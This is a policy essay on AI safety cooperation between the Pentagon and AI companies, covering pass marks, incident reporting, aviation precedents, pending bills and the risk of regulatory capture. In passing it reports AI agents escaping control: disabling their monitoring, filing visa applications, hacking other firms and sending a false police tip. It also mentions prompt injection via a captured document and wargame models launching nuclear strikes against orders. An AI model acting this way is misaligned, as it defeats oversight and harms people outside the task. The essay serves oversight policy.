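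This requires the company to tell the Pentagon about every change. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's published terms, which are three months older, leave the company free to update its classifiers. An update that blocks a new method of attack might also block a legitimate military task, and it is unclear whether such an update would count as a material change. The contract could list which changes need approval, and let the company make urgent security repairs without waiting for approval if it reports them the same day.

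### Pressure for speed

The same memorandum tells agencies to make the best models available "without delay". It also drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Pentagon had already halved its operational test office in 2025, according to Khlaaf. In *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Shanahan warned that troops will discover the faults in battle if fear of losing to China cuts testing short.

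Speed matters because delay can leave troops with a worse model. Suppose a headquarters produces 1,000 summaries a day, 100 of which should each mention a protected site. A model that omits 1 in 1,000 sites will make about three omissions in 30 days, and one twice as good will make one or two. If the new model is better, a month of testing will mean one or two extra omissions. But nobody knows whether it is better until someone tests it. According to Vincent, Emil Michael said in September that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT more than Claude and found Grok much faster, but those reports don't measure how often each model omits a protected site.

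Running the two models in parallel would ease the conflict. For a month, the new model would summarise the same reports as the old one, while analysts kept using only the old model's summaries. At 100 relevant cases a day, this would yield 3,000 real cases in 30 days, though someone would still have to check the summaries against the original reports. For low-risk work, such as drafting travel forms, the military could skip the trial and correct mistakes as they appear.

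### Who sets the pass mark

The mission should determine the pass mark, so the military has the better claim to set it. A company isn't accountable for a strike, and it has an interest in a mark that its product can meet. But an official under pressure to deploy a model has a similar interest, so the mark should be written down before anyone sees the results.

The government's new programme for testing AI models' hacking abilities shows what can go wrong. Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models cross a classified threshold. Companies may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release those models to other partners. The government shares its assessments with the companies only "as appropriate". Christopher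 Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours new technology, objected in Breaking Defense (2026) that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The White House finished the programme's details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help both hackers and companies that wanted to train their models to pass it. But a company can know the pass mark and the scoring rules without seeing the questions. If it learns only that its model failed, it can't repair the fault or point out a mistake in the scoring.

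The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while the government makes the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on the AI companies for money, but they rely on Pentagon funding, so a company in a dispute with the Pentagon might not consider them neutral. Letting the company nominate one expert with a security clearance to examine the scoring would help.

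A company may also have its own reliability threshold. Anthropic has not published a figure for how reliable Claude would have to be for use in lethal autonomous warfare. If it did, the Pentagon would know which part of Anthropic's refusal a more reliable model could remove.

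## Reporting failures to each other

A model can pass 3,000 trials and still fail when troops use it in a way that nobody tested. The military will usually see that kind of fault first, while the company will be the first to see others, in its own laboratories or through complaints from civilian customers. A reporting system would let each warn the other before a fault hurts someone, or at least before it hurts someone again.

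### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or behaved in a way that could have caused it. A near miss is an incident that did no harm, either because someone caught the error or through luck. For example, a model might leave a clinic out of a summary, and an analyst might notice the clinic in the original report. The same omission could have led to a fatal strike, so engineers can learn nearly as much from it as from one that did.

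Officers and engineers would count different events. The military's safety standard, 882E, centres on mishaps, which do actual harm, while AI companies worry more about a model that escapes their control. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a view similar to the companies' in voluntary guidance on training and evaluating AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An agent that obeys an enemy's hidden instruction does not count. The guidance also defines a control near miss, which stops short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

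A House subcommittee proposed a broader definition in May 2026, as part of a Pentagon reporting programme in the draft annual defence bill. It would cover unintended harm, whether actual or foreseeable, as well as systems that operate outside their approved limits or whose performance becomes materially worse, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

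| Event | Mishap under 882E? | Control incident? | Incident in the House proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary omits a clinic and a strike kills patients | Yes, if the deaths count as unintended | No | Yes |
| An analyst catches the omission in time | No | No | Yes |
| An agent switches off its monitoring in a company laboratory | No | Yes | Probably, if the Pentagon is buying the system |
| A model obeys an order that an enemy hid in a captured document | Only if harm follows | No | Yes |
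| A safeguard makes a model refuse a lawful task | Only if harm follows | No | Possibly, as worse performance |

If the Pentagon counted only mishaps and the company only control incidents, both would miss the omission that the analyst caught, even though it could warn them of a problem before it does serious harm. The House definition would cover the omission, but Wiley calls the wording "incredibly broad", and it might also cover every slow reply. A short form could make the number of reports manageable. People filing reports would state how bad the result could have been and whether anyone had told the model to do what it did, so that each side could sort the reports by what it cares about.

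### How aviation does it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details, and they remove anything that identifies the reporter. They alert the FAA to urgent dangers, and publish reports in a database and a newsletter. A pilot who broke a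 rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A reporting system for the Pentagon and the AI companies would need the same features as NASA's. People may report anything that seemed unsafe, and they have ten days to do it. NASA, which receives the reports, cannot punish anyone, and the person reporting has some legal protection. The system also passes the lesson on to people the reporter doesn't know, a channel the TWA crew lacked.

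The comparison with aviation fails in two ways. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but the Pentagon has so few AI suppliers that people in the industry could often guess whose model was at fault. Pilots also tend to notice when two aircraft pass too close, while an analyst may never notice that a model's summary left out a fact. The military would have to look for such omissions itself, by checking a sample of summaries against the original reports.

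Publishing failure reports is also riskier for the military than for aviation, because an enemy who learned that a model overlooks a certain kind of vehicle would use more of those vehicles. And while the FAA gives up little when it waives a fine, the Pentagon is a customer, so it can promise not to punish a company for a report and still buy the next model from a competitor.

### The Senate bill

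Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in autumn 2026. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would describe their security measures and say who has access to a model's weights and training. They would also report sabotage, unauthorised access, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt.

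The bill sets three time limits:

- 72 hours from discovery for a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.
- Seven days for a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour, counted from when the company discovers that the problem is material.
- 90 days, at most, between certifications that everything the company has told the Pentagon is still accurate and complete.

The secretary would also issue guidance to the same contractors, which would be voluntary, unlike the reporting rules. The bill's title suggests that the guidance would deal with security practices.

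Under the bill, the Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers' security, but the bill is a poor fit for ordinary mistakes. A model that omits clinics has not been sabotaged and has not evaded anything. The seven-day limit also depends on the company judging what is material, which is hard to do without knowing how the military uses the model. Vincent describes only duties that companies owe to the Pentagon, so the companies would learn nothing new about failures in the field. A firm whose model reaches the military only through an integrator, as Claude did through Palantir, might fall outside the rules.

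The bill has apparently not advanced on its own since October, but part of it may become law through the annual defence bill. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described bipartisan language in the defence bill that would make AI companies with government contracts report potential insider threats. That is the narrowest part of the original proposal and the least concerned with how models fail.

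### What the Super Intelligence Force demands

The White House moved faster. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The demand covers every AI company, whether or not it works for the Pentagon. It came after Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested had filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's real website.

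The task force's only deadline is "immediately". It did not define an incident or make clear whether the time to report runs from the event or from its discovery. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. By Hoefer's account, the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, more than two months after the event but only a week or two after discovering it. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company can delay reporting by not monitoring its models, so the rule would also need to require monitoring. Some state laws set limits of 24 hours to 15 days, but none of 2026's escaped agents has clearly met those laws' thresholds, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

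The task force called reporting "not optional", but its statement named no penalty, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The task force did ask Emil Michael to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

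Michael, who also negotiates the companies' contracts, is an awkward choice for the same reason that the FAA was. He could still design a good system if the reports went to someone outside his organisation, which rules out the Pentagon's own AI office. NIST would be a better recipient because it doesn't buy weapons or punish anyone, and the October guidance already provides a channel for reporting incidents and near misses to it.

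### What CNAS recommended

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) had warned a year earlier that voluntary sharing would probably not be enough once companies had more to lose from openness. The think tank wanted the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing in case it was needed, and Congress to give AI whistleblowers more protection.

CNAS recommended closer links between the agencies that would respond together to an incident, and said AI companies should help update CISA's response playbooks. It wanted the AI industry represented in the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body for exchanging warnings. It also proposed regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, a mechanism for reviewing past incidents, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond during an incident.

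CNAS was writing mainly about large emergencies, which, unlike a wrong summary at one headquarters, need many agencies at once. The review afterwards matters in both cases, and it is the weakest part of current practice. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, finds that current rules do not reliably lead to an independent investigation or spread the lessons across the industry.

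Members of Congress have proposed several ways to improve the reporting of failures. A bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Such a board could examine a model's mistakes as well as attacks on it. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is meant to improve how the government tracks security and safety incidents. Senator Jim Banks (2026) has proposed an exemption from competition law so that AI companies can warn each other of defined national security risks. The exemption would probably not cover innocent mistakes, because Banks designed it for hostile threats such as the theft of models.

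### Wrong coordinates after an update

Suppose a company delivers an update to a model on a classified network. The Pentagon runs a short test, finds nothing wrong and installs the update. Among other tasks, the model converts the seconds in coordinates to decimal minutes. A report places a radar at 33 degrees, 18 minutes and 30 seconds north. Thirty seconds is half a minute, so the model should write 18.5 minutes, but after the update it writes 18.30. A minute of latitude is about 1,850 metres, so the error puts the radar's recorded position about 370 metres too far south, on a block of flats.

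On Wednesday an analyst compares the point with a satellite image, sees flats where the radar should be, and corrects the position by hand. Without a reporting system, the matter would probably end there, and the next analyst might not check the image. With one, the warning could travel like this:

| When | Who learns of it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | The receiver's cleared staff | The full record, including the target |
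| Thursday morning | Every unit using the model, and the integrator | An order to go back to the old version and recheck coordinates |
| Thursday afternoon | The company's cleared engineers | The prompt, the answer and the model version |
| Friday | The company's other engineers | "Since the last update, the model may treat seconds as hundredths of a minute" |
| The following week | Other suppliers | 200 invented coordinates to convert |

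The company's uncleared engineers don't need to know the place, the target or the unit. They can make up a thousand coordinates, reproduce the fault and trace it to a change in training. They can also warn a civilian rescue service that uses the same model. If the model converts everything correctly, the fault may be in the integrator's software, which is a good reason to include the integrator on Thursday.

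The receiver has the harder job of finding every coordinate the model converted between Monday and Thursday, some of which may already be in an approved strike plan. It can do this only if the system kept complete logs. The October guidance recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs during training and evaluation, and the military would need the same for systems in use.

If the analyst had missed the error and the strike had gone ahead, an investigation might have kept the details secret for months, and the company might never have learned that anyone had died. But the one-sentence warning contains no details of the strike, so it could still have gone out on Friday. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a health statistics portal, and that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings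 before finishing its investigation.

A land surveyor might also find the fault and complain to the company. Its engineers, unaware that a military headquarters uses the same function to locate targets, might see a minor bug and schedule a repair for the next month. Under the Senate bill, the seven days might never begin. The Pentagon could prevent this by giving each supplier a short list of functions, such as converting coordinates and translating numbers, and asking it to report any fault in them within a day. The list would be unclassified but would reveal very little to an enemy.

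### Why a company might stay silent

A useful report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that these facts would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The government has begun to offer some relief from this legal risk. On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Marchive's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that the task force also encouraged regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says this leniency would last 12 months, possibly longer.

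That is a large change from October's threats, but federal regulators cannot stop a private lawsuit or a state prosecution, and a company may worry about what happens after the twelve months end. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the older law protecting companies when they share information on cyber threats was also due to expire in December.

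The armed forces' investigations of their own aircraft crashes are a better precedent. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements for discipline or in court, and the promise can extend to a manufacturer's representatives. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence, so victims and courts can still get the facts. The same division would work for AI. The company would give its candid explanation to the safety investigators, and both investigations would have access to the logs.

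The fear of losing business is harder to remove. Under the House proposal, a person who reports in good faith is not subject to adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. An official could open an inquiry in response to the report, then cancel the contract on the basis of the inquiry. But a stronger promise might force the Pentagon to keep paying for a dangerous model. A workable rule would let the Pentagon suspend any model at any time, give the company a fixed period to repair it, and allow contract penalties only for faults the company knew about and hid.

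Companies also have a recent reason to doubt such promises, since a question about the Maduro operation became part of the case against Anthropic. A statute would reassure them more than a memo, because the next defence secretary could withdraw a memo. The House proposal would be a statute, and would protect employees of contractors and subcontractors as well as troops, so an engineer could report a fault that the company preferred to keep quiet. Wiley expects some companies would respond by showing the government fewer unfinished models. That would be a real loss, though the Pentagon could limit it by making early access a condition of the contract.

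Even with good legal protection, honest companies could look worse than careless ones. If one supplier reports 40 faults in a year and another reports two, the second may have the better model, or it may not be looking for faults. NASA warns users of its aviation database that they cannot infer how often something happens from the number of voluntary reports. Officials who choose between models should compare failure rates from the Pentagon's own tests, and should test models more closely when their suppliers report almost no faults.

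## Whether safety should be settled in private talks

A glossary, a working group, joint tests and a reporting system would all connect the Pentagon with its suppliers. Civilians in war zones, most soldiers, and Americans whose location records an agency might buy would have no part in them. A critic of the whole plan can therefore object that the Pentagon and its suppliers may come to understand each other very well, and then agree on terms that suit them both and leave everyone else unprotected.

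Political scientists speak of "capture" when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The Pentagon is mainly a customer of the AI companies, but the worry is similar. The objection needs these premises:

1. The Pentagon and the AI companies both gain from wide and rapid use of the models.
2. Much of the harm from unsafe use falls on people who take no part in the talks.
3. Those people cannot see the terms well enough to object to them.
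4. Nobody else corrects the terms on their behalf.
5. Better dialogue makes such terms easier to agree on.

If all five are true, dialogue could make people less safe, because it would remove misunderstandings that now delay a bad agreement.

### Whether the two sides want the same thing

Both sides want the models in use. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 includes the line "speed wins" and describes moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment". The companies want the contracts, and in the July 2025 contracts they promised feedback on the Pentagon's plans so that it could deliver AI to troops on a large scale.

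But the Pentagon and AI companies can both want the military to use AI without wanting it to use unsafe AI. A model that misidentifies aircraft could kill American pilots, as the Patriot system did in 2003, and the Pentagon has strong reason to prevent that. The two sides can also understand each other and still fail to agree. Anthropic and the Pentagon talked for three months, and the talks ended with Anthropic blacklisted. Talks are more likely to produce a bargain that suits both sides when the harm barely affects either of them, as with a gradual loss of privacy or the deaths of foreigners whom few Americans hear about.

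### Who bears the harm

Americans under surveillance can vote and sue in response, but only if they find out about it. Soldiers have commanders who want to keep them alive and families who can write to Congress. Foreign civilians have none of these protections, so the premise about absent people is strongest for them.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that a missile hit a school near a military base on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, killing 175 people, mostly young girls. Some people suspected that Claude was involved. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed the Maven Smart System and the officials behind it more than Claude. Baker said Maven relied on old information, since the school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,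 told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part, according to Biddle.

If a supplier's chief executive cannot answer that question, the families have little chance of answering it. Officers can speak for civilians in the talks, and the law of war requires them to consider civilian harm. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on assessing that harm, so fewer officials now have the job of raising it.

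### The contracts made public in September 2026

The Intercept sued over the July 2025 contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The briefings and risk forecasts in them would serve Lewis's plan well. But the companies also agreed to help shape the rules for using their own products. They were to inform the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, and Google was to lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

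Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described companies taking over decisions about life-and-death risks as a "subversion of democratic processes." Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the companies were much more closely involved in the military's AI work than people had understood, which made her doubt the limits they say they have put on its use.

The released pages don't fully support Khlaaf's charge. They let the companies advise, but none gives a company the power to decide how much risk is acceptable. Still, when only the company knows the product, its advice can effectively decide the question. The government also blacked out the descriptions of work it later added to the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' role has grown.

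One disputed clause illustrates the problem. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI replied that the document was a draft, that the company had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract contains the phrase. But the government's lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours and said days later that the document was not the final text. Neither side has released the final text.

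Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals, such as a model declining to summarise a casualty report because it mentions violence. If OpenAI's account is right, the episode counts against the capture objection, because a supplier turned down something its customer wanted. But only the two parties can check whether it is right, which is what the critics object to.

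Public attention seems to have improved one agreement, since OpenAI announced its stronger wording on surveillance only after critics attacked the first version. The company did not publish the rest of the contract. The Intercept (2026) quoted Mulligan, an OpenAI official, telling a critic that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

### The White House's closed talks

On 4 August 2026, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to review a draft of the government's voluntary programme for testing new models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face,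 and Anthropic had since confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports the defence that the programme touches on national security and that the document will keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute answered that officials may have good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme works.

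The secrecy may also have weakened the programme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it. A Semafor columnist pointed out that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but suspected that the government had little to hide yet.

Senate Democrats also complained on the day of the meeting, though not mainly about secrecy. They attacked the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach" and argued that unclear policy was driving American companies to cheaper Chinese models, Gioino (2026) reported. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported the next day that technology companies were also pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming, a mixture of safety and sales that a critic would expect.

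The August talks are mixed evidence of capture. The government let the companies see rules that it kept from everyone else. But in June it had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company improved their security, which a captured government would be unlikely to do. The programme tests whether models can hack, so the talks provide little evidence of what officials and companies would agree on about AI in war.

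### Limits set by Congress

Congress could set the use limits instead. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, whereas contract terms vary by company. Google's April agreement for "all lawful use" is reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Legislation would also address the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic's executives have no mandate to restrict the military.

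Congress usually legislates on the military through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2026 is in force. The main proposals since then are in the House and Senate versions of the 2027 bill and in separate bills.

| Measure | Main provisions on military AI | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act | The Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives the autonomous-weapons directive, and must develop a common way to assess AI models by June 2027 | Law |
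| Senate committee's 2027 bill | Operators can supervise and stop a weapon; realistic tests; a central record of failures and near misses; no AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Committee approved it 18–9 in June |
| House committee's 2027 bill | A new autonomous-weapons policy within a year, with procedures to identify the commander responsible | The full House has passed its version of the bill |
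| Gillibrand's bill (S. 4656) | Also bans AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons | Went to committee on 2 June |
| S. 4682 | Requires human judgment for "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons | Introduced |

The Senate committee's text has support from both parties. The Arms Control Association reports that it largely follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. It also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who then voted against the whole defence bill over its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

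The text is much weaker on surveillance than on weapons. Other Democrats had proposed more specific protections for people in the United States, but the committee chose the vaguer wording. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not mention the existing power to waive senior review in an emergency, so it is unclear whether that power would survive. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) conclude in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the efforts in Congress still leave important gaps for civilians.

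One gap is that rules for autonomous weapons do not cover an analyst who has only 20 seconds per target. The broader wording of S. 4682 might cover this case, if "capability" was meant to include software that only makes recommendations.

The Senate has been slow to act on the defence bill. Senators withdrew the motion to take it up on 23 July, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A week later the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong AI limits in the final version. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December, and negotiators could still weaken or drop the Senate's limits.

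The premise that nobody else corrects the terms is therefore too strong. Congress has taken an interest in the directive for several years. The 2024 act requires a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes it, and the 2025 act requires annual reports on the weapons the Pentagon approves. But these laws mostly require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it has done, and few of them forbid anything.

### Independent assessment

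Someone also needs to check that the Pentagon keeps to any legal limit. At a minimum, an independent assessor of the kind Khlaaf wants should not be selling the model or in a hurry to deploy it, and should have enough access to test it properly and the freedom to publish a summary.

Nobody quite meets that description today. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, neither sells models nor uses them in combat. But it tests them only under agreements with the companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials have also reportedly told it to stop publishing. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking weapons. The administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so the office might have a legal duty to test without enough staff.

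The Brennan Center also points out that the companies own much of the information about how their systems work. The Pentagon may not have the data to monitor those systems, and an outside assessor would start with even less. A law on independent assessment would need to give assessors a right of access to that information.

It would also need to cover the right systems. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must assess every "major" AI system by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A travel-booking assistant would easily meet that threshold, but a program that 40 analysts use to rank targets might not, even though its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess systems below the threshold. A better rule would consider how much harm a system could do as well as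 how many employees use it.

### What outside researchers can add

Researchers with no access to secrets have already produced findings that both sides ought to know about. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five ordinary language models played the leaders of rival countries. They could choose actions such as trade deals, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. All five tended to escalate early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and found that models that reasoned for longer were no safer.

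A game differs from a war, and those models are now old. But the experiments needed no clearances or contracts, and anyone could repeat them with current models. Neither the Pentagon nor a supplier has an obvious commercial or military reason to publish such a result.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory but write in a personal capacity, want AI researchers to help lead arms control. They note that inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same. Experts have no comparable measurement for an AI model. Until they do, outside researchers cannot verify a model's safety from a distance, and some of them will need to observe it operating in the military's own systems.

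### The case for talking in private

Defenders of the talks can reply that legislators need technical knowledge that only officers and engineers have. The 2026 act is some evidence for this. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress told the Pentagon to build "governance structures" and to rate models by "use case-based risk", but left both terms undefined. People who had worked through the case of the hurried analyst could have helped Congress define them more exactly.

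This is a good argument for holding talks, but it doesn't justify keeping Congress out of them. The 2026 act also created a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It was due to be set up by 1 April, but by the end of June Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. What officials learn in private helps lawmakers only if someone is required to pass it on.

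The strongest reason for private talks is secrecy, because test questions and some known weaknesses have to stay hidden. Chilson's distinction between the test and the way the programme works answers much of this concern, since the test can stay secret while the programme publishes who decides, what rule they apply and whether a company may appeal. Publishing those details would not help an enemy find targets.

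Defenders of private talks can also rightly say that law is slow. The Pentagon's first full assessments under the 2026 act are due two years after Congress passed it, and companies release new models many times a year. OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened a surveillance clause in days. But the Pentagon can also loosen a policy quickly. In June the president ordered a rewrite of the autonomous-weapons directive, and a statute would limit how far the Pentagon could loosen it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them, though a divided Congress might let a useful limit lapse.

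### Opening the talks to outside scrutiny

The two sides could keep reports of faults private and make decisions about acceptable risk public. A company that finds its model converting coordinates wrongly needs to warn the military quickly and without fear of publicity. An agreement that a model may rank targets, or may omit one protected site in 1,000, exposes other people to danger, so they or someone acting for them should be able to learn of it.

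Publishing minutes of the talks would be a start. In the clinic case, the minutes could record that a model sometimes omits protected sites from long sets of reports, that the Pentagon will add a separate check against the no-strike list by March, and which official accepted the risk until then. They would leave out the town's name. Minutes would also have settled the argument over "minimal refusal rates" by showing whether OpenAI rejected the phrase and what replaced it.

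The minutes could record decisions and reasons but not who said what, and could be published after 90 days, to help participants speak frankly. Companies would still be somewhat guarded, which is another reason to keep fault reporting separate.

The talks also need outside members. The working group that OpenAI announced in March could add a specialist in civilian harm, a recently retired sergeant who has used such systems in the field, a privacy lawyer and an independent tester. They would need clearances and the right to publish an unclassified dissent, and they could not receive income from the suppliers. If the Pentagon alone appointed them, it could choose people likely to agree with it, or dismiss the whole group, as a new defense secretary did with the members of most advisory boards in 2021. The leaders of both parties on the armed services committees could appoint them for fixed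 terms instead.

The 2026 act already provides a model for reports to Congress. When the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days, giving its reasons and the expected length of the waiver. The notice is unclassified, but classified details can go in an annex. Congress could require the same notice whenever the Pentagon and a company add, loosen or remove a use limit or safeguard that affects the use of force or the surveillance of Americans. Under that rule, Congress would have learned of the clause on refusals from the Pentagon instead of from a newspaper's lawsuit.

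Such reports only help if somebody reads them. Basumallik and colleagues think that even one or two persistent members of Congress can keep the Pentagon focused on a subject, and Senator Jim Banks tried to do so in March by asking Hegseth for a briefing on the committee for advanced AI. Foreign civilians will still depend on other people to speak for them. The family above the clinic did not choose the specialist in civilian harm to represent them, but before anyone approves the model, the specialist could at least ask how often it misses a building like theirs.
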